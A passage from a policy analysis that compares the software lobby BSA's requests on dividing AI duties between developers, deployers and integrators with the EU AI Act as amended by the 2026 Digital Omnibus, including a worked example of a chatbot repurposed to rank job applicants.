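Two years earlier, BSA had objected to requiring developers to forbid high-risk uses by contract. The two requests are compatible, because a company can want the right to refuse certain uses without wanting the law to require it. But the right to limit liability is hard to justify by the principle that duties should go to whoever can best prevent harm, because it would let a developer limit its liability even where a customer's misuse was easy to foresee and the developer could have made it harder.

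That autumn, the negotiators considered stricter rules for the most capable models. A compromise described by the Council of the EU (2023) had "only very limited obligations" and codes of practice for general-purpose models, and used two numerical thresholds to identify models with systemic risks. On 27 November, BSA and five other associations objected to such categories in their *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), which quotes no spokesperson. They argued that labels like "highly capable" had no clear link to the risk of the systems that companies build with a model.

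But the six associations also wanted the Act to "formalize a mechanism" for sharing information about a model's capabilities and limitations between its provider and deployers. BSA's 2021 amendment had included no such mechanism. The provider has most of that information, so the mechanism would be of little use unless it required the provider to share it. The associations were in effect asking for a duty on model developers, though they didn't use the word "duty".

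### Do separate roles mean an exemption?

BSA argued that the Act should regulate AI according to the risk of its use, and that duties should go to the company best placed to carry them out. These two ideas can lead to different answers. BSA's objections in late 2022 rested mainly on the first, which supports light duties on models that people mostly use harmlessly but doesn't settle which company should carry those duties.

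The second idea supports giving model developers duties of their own. They choose the training data, can test for flaws that appear across many uses, and know the model's limits better than their customers. In its 2020 paper, BSA itself made developers responsible for describing an AI system's capabilities and limitations. A customer needs that description at least as much for a general-purpose system, because nobody designed it for the customer's task.

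The same principle limits what the law can reasonably require of developers. Company B cannot design human oversight for an office it has never seen. The French text went too far by replacing the intended purpose with every possible high-risk use, as did the civil society groups by asking developers to meet all the high-risk requirements. The principle supports a middle course, in which the customer becomes the provider of the high-risk system and the developer has a shorter list of duties for the model.

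The terms "developer" and "deployer" obscure the position of companies that build products on another company's model. In its 2021 paper, BSA used "deployer" both for companies that combine models into larger systems and for those that simply use a model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A BSA member that builds recruitment software on another company's model is an integrator, between the model's supplier and the employers that use the software. BSA's 2021 amendment would have made that member the provider of a high-risk system without giving it a right to the information about the model that it needed to comply.

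## How far does the final Act match what BSA asked for?

The final Act follows BSA closely on who becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but not on general-purpose models. As BSA had asked in 2021, a customer that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes its provider. But providers still carry most of the duties for high-risk systems, and companies that make general-purpose models have duties regardless of how their customers use the models.

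The table compares BSA's main requests with Regulation 2024/1689 as amended in July 2026 by the "Digital Omnibus" (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). "Joint" marks requests that BSA made with other associations.

| BSA's request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate duties for developers and deployers (2020) | Provider duties in Articles 8 to 17, deployer duties in Article 26 | Match |
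| A distinction between businesses that deploy AI and individual users (2021) | "Deployer", for professional use only (Article 3) | Match |
| Provider status for whoever turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use (2021) | Article 25(1)(c) | Match |
| A right for developers to forbid high-risk uses (2023, joint) | A supplier that clearly rules them out need not help a customer who goes ahead (Article 25(2)) | Match |
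| No demand for complete, error-free data (2021) | Complete and error-free "to the best extent possible" (Article 10) | Close match |
| Impact assessments by deployers (2020), later by developers too (2023) | Required of some deployers only (Article 27) | Partial |
| No provider duties for suppliers of models, data and tools (2021) | Suppliers must agree in writing on information and help (Article 25(4)) | Partial |
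| Freedom to divide duties by contract (2020) | Mentioned only for companies that rebrand a high-risk system (Article 25(1)(a)) | Partial |
| Information sharing between model providers and deployers (2023, joint) | Model providers must inform companies that build systems on the model (Article 53) | Partial |
| A larger share of risk management for deployers (2021) | More deployer duties than in the draft, but providers still carry most | Mostly not |
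| Rules for general-purpose models only in high-risk uses (2023, joint) | Duties whatever the use, and more for the most capable models (Articles 51 to 55) | Mismatch |

### Duties for high-risk systems

BSA got the word "deployer" and the distinction it wanted, but lawmakers did not adopt its test of who determines the "purposes and means". The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, depend instead on who supplies the system under its own name, and for what purpose.

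The provider's sales and promotional material, instructions and technical documentation all help define a system's intended purpose. A company that advertises a general text tool to recruiters may therefore give it a high-risk purpose, and could not then argue that the customer chose that use.

Besides managing risks and documenting the system, the provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system, keep the logs that are under its control, draw up a declaration of conformity and register the system, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*. BSA did get a softer rule on data quality.

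Besides following the instructions and overseeing the system, deployers must keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. They must also ensure input data are relevant and representative, but only as far as they control those data, a limit that closely fits the spirit of BSA's principle.

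In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024) calls the deployer's obligations "very limited" and considers this a weakness of the Act. She and BSA agree that deployers should do more, but she also wants stricter rules for providers.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out an impact assessment, a duty that the 2021 draft did not contain. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, it binds public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A bank must assess its loan-scoring tool, while a private employer that screens job applicants with AI usually has no such duty. BSA's principle can't explain this difference, since the employer knows its hiring process as well as the bank knows its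 lending.

National authorities may be able to ask deployers for more than the Act requires. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a journal article about public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, whereas the provider's duties are fully harmonised across the EU. If that is right, a public body's duties could vary by country while its supplier's stay the same.

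### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended, a company becomes a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It does not have to retrain the system. A firm that buys a general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to rank job applicants would probably become a provider, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

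The firm probably couldn't rely on Article 6's exemption for systems that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, even if it argued that the ranking merely prepares a human decision. As Wachter notes, a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on their skills and work history is very likely profiling.

The firm therefore has all of the provider's duties. It may carry out the conformity assessment itself, and nobody has to publish the result. It must also look for bias, although the Act does not define bias or explain how to measure it. Wachter reports that thirteen of the twenty most popular bias tests fall short of European and UK non-discrimination law, so a firm could test carefully but use one of those thirteen.

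If the firm ranks its own applicants, it is both provider and deployer. If it sells the tool to other employers, they become the deployers and must tell applicants about it. In both cases, a rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation.

The chatbot's original supplier stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help the firm comply. Since the 2026 amendment, this includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the firm targeted access for testing. BSA's 2021 proposal included no such right to information.

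The supplier does not owe this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. The French presidency's 2022 text denied this exemption to suppliers with sufficient reason to expect misuse, but Article 25 does not. A customer that ignores the restriction takes on all the provider's duties and cannot claim the supplier's help under this rule.

The firm could cite Article 25(4), which has no similar exception and requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. But a supplier that forbids a use seems unlikely to sign an agreement to support it. The firm should probably choose another supplier. If it goes ahead anyway, applicants will be subject to a tool that its own provider cannot properly examine.

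### Model duties and Boué's remark

All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* notes that Article 53 also requires them to inform companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The Commission explains that these companies need the information partly to meet their own obligations. The firm in the hiring example could use this right to information if it built its tool directly on a general-purpose model.

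Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations), though a provider can try to show otherwise. In November 2023, BSA and its allies had opposed special categories like this one.

In November 2024, Boué contrasted the Act's approach with "regulating the underlying models". That is wrong as a description of the whole Act, because the model rules had become law three months earlier, although they did not yet apply. But he was talking about companies that refine a licensed model, and the high-risk rules can cover that.

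A lender that retrains a high-risk loan tool on its own records becomes the tool's provider if the change affects the tool's compliance and the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment. If the original provider did plan for the change, it keeps the provider's duties. Providers can therefore influence who has these duties by deciding which changes to plan for.

Boué may also have meant that the Act puts few limits on what most models can do. Wachter agrees that the model rules rely heavily on disclosure, but sees this as a flaw. She compares it to telling villagers that their well contains lead and leaving each household to fit a filter. Boué's remark would still not fit the most capable models, whose providers must reduce risks as well as document them.

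### Did BSA influence the result?

There is little evidence that BSA caused the provisions it liked. The Commission's draft already separated providers from users, and BSA had taken its main principle from the Commission's 2020 White Paper. Others wanted similar rules, including ten civil society groups, which asked for responsibility to follow control and capability, and CCIA Europe, which led the joint industry letter of September 2023.

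If BSA influenced the final Act, it most likely did so in the rule on general-purpose systems used for high-risk purposes, though the Slovenian presidency's similar text may have come from member states. A lawmaker's amendment copied from BSA's paper, or a negotiator's statement that they used the paper, would be stronger evidence.

BSA did not claim credit for particular articles in its statements at the time. Quattrocchi congratulated the EU institutions in December 2023, and in BSA's *Closer and Stronger* (2024) he welcomed the Parliament's vote and looked ahead to the guidelines. A lobby group has reasons to welcome a law it will have to work with, so these statements are weak evidence of whether BSA got what it asked for.

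Wachter argues more broadly that lobbying by large technology companies and member states "water[ed] down" the Act. Her most specific example is the dispute over general-purpose AI in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy tried to remove most of the rules. She attributes their opposition largely to lobbying by two model developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. She writes that lobbying might also explain why providers can decide for themselves that a system isn't high-risk and sell it without waiting for approval, but that this "remains speculative".

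Her account makes it plausible that industry pressure weakened the model rules. BSA opposed parts of those rules in the same month, so it may have added to the pressure. The model duties survived, but they might have been stricter without BSA's opposition.

### Where the line is still in dispute

The Act does not explicitly settle the dispute over when changing a model makes a company its provider. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* considered it likely that a company would qualify if it fine-tuned a model into a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

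In May 2025, Valembois criticized the draft guidelines' reliance on computing power as "an arbitrary threshold" (BSA (2025)). BSA wanted modifiers to count as providers only if they significantly increased a model's core capabilities and risks. Valembois gave the example of a company that adjusts a model to filter emails. That company and the firm that ranks job applicants would almost certainly both stay far below the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute, but the second firm would still be the provider of a high-risk system.

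BSA argues more convincingly that computing power is a poor measure of risk. A modification that uses little computing power can remove a model's safeguards, and BSA's test might cover such a change when the threshold would not. Wachter also criticises computing thresholds, because smaller models can cause many of the same harms. But a company can estimate how much computing power a modification will use before starting it, whereas judging a change in capabilities requires testing and leaves more room for disagreement. The Commission kept the threshold, and BSA (2025) complained that it would have to be updated repeatedly.

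BSA's 2026 paper, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, adds a separate role for "integrators", which its 2021 paper had grouped with deployers. According to the 2026 paper, an integrator knows what it changed but usually has little insight into the model's original training or the customer's use. The paper does not set out which duties integrators should have. Under the Act, an integrator that sells a recruitment tool under its own name is the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has little insight into either.

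BSA disputes who should bear the transparency duties in Article 50, which already apply. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. In June 2026, BSA argued that these duties should go to whoever controls how a system is deployed and presented to users. Its concern is reasonable where a customer designs its own chat window, because the customer can hide or delete the supplier's notice. It is less clear who controls the presentation when an AI agent contacts strangers on a customer's behalf. Even so, the supplier should keep some responsibility, because it can build in a notice and make it hard to remove.

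The Digital Omnibus changed the division of duties as well as the timetable. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law added AI models to the supplies that need a written agreement under Article 25(4), and it allows fines for suppliers that fail to cooperate. But it kept the exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses. The threat of fines may therefore lead more suppliers to rule out those uses.

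The same law bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. A provider can break it by selling a system that foreseeably produces the material and lacks adequate safeguards, even if the provider never intended such use. Lawmakers made providers responsible for preventing some misuse by their customers, whereas in the 2023 letter industry had wanted developers to be able to limit their liability for what others do.

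Many of the Act's main rules on roles do not apply yet. The final amendment sets fixed dates for the high-risk duties, rather than tying them to technical standards.

| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
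| Ban on abusive sexual material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, including Articles 25 to 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by product safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the firm with the ranking tool does not yet have a high-risk provider's duties, and its supplier does not yet have to help under Article 25. If the firm puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the firm significantly changes the tool's design. Public authorities that use such tools, and the providers of those tools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.
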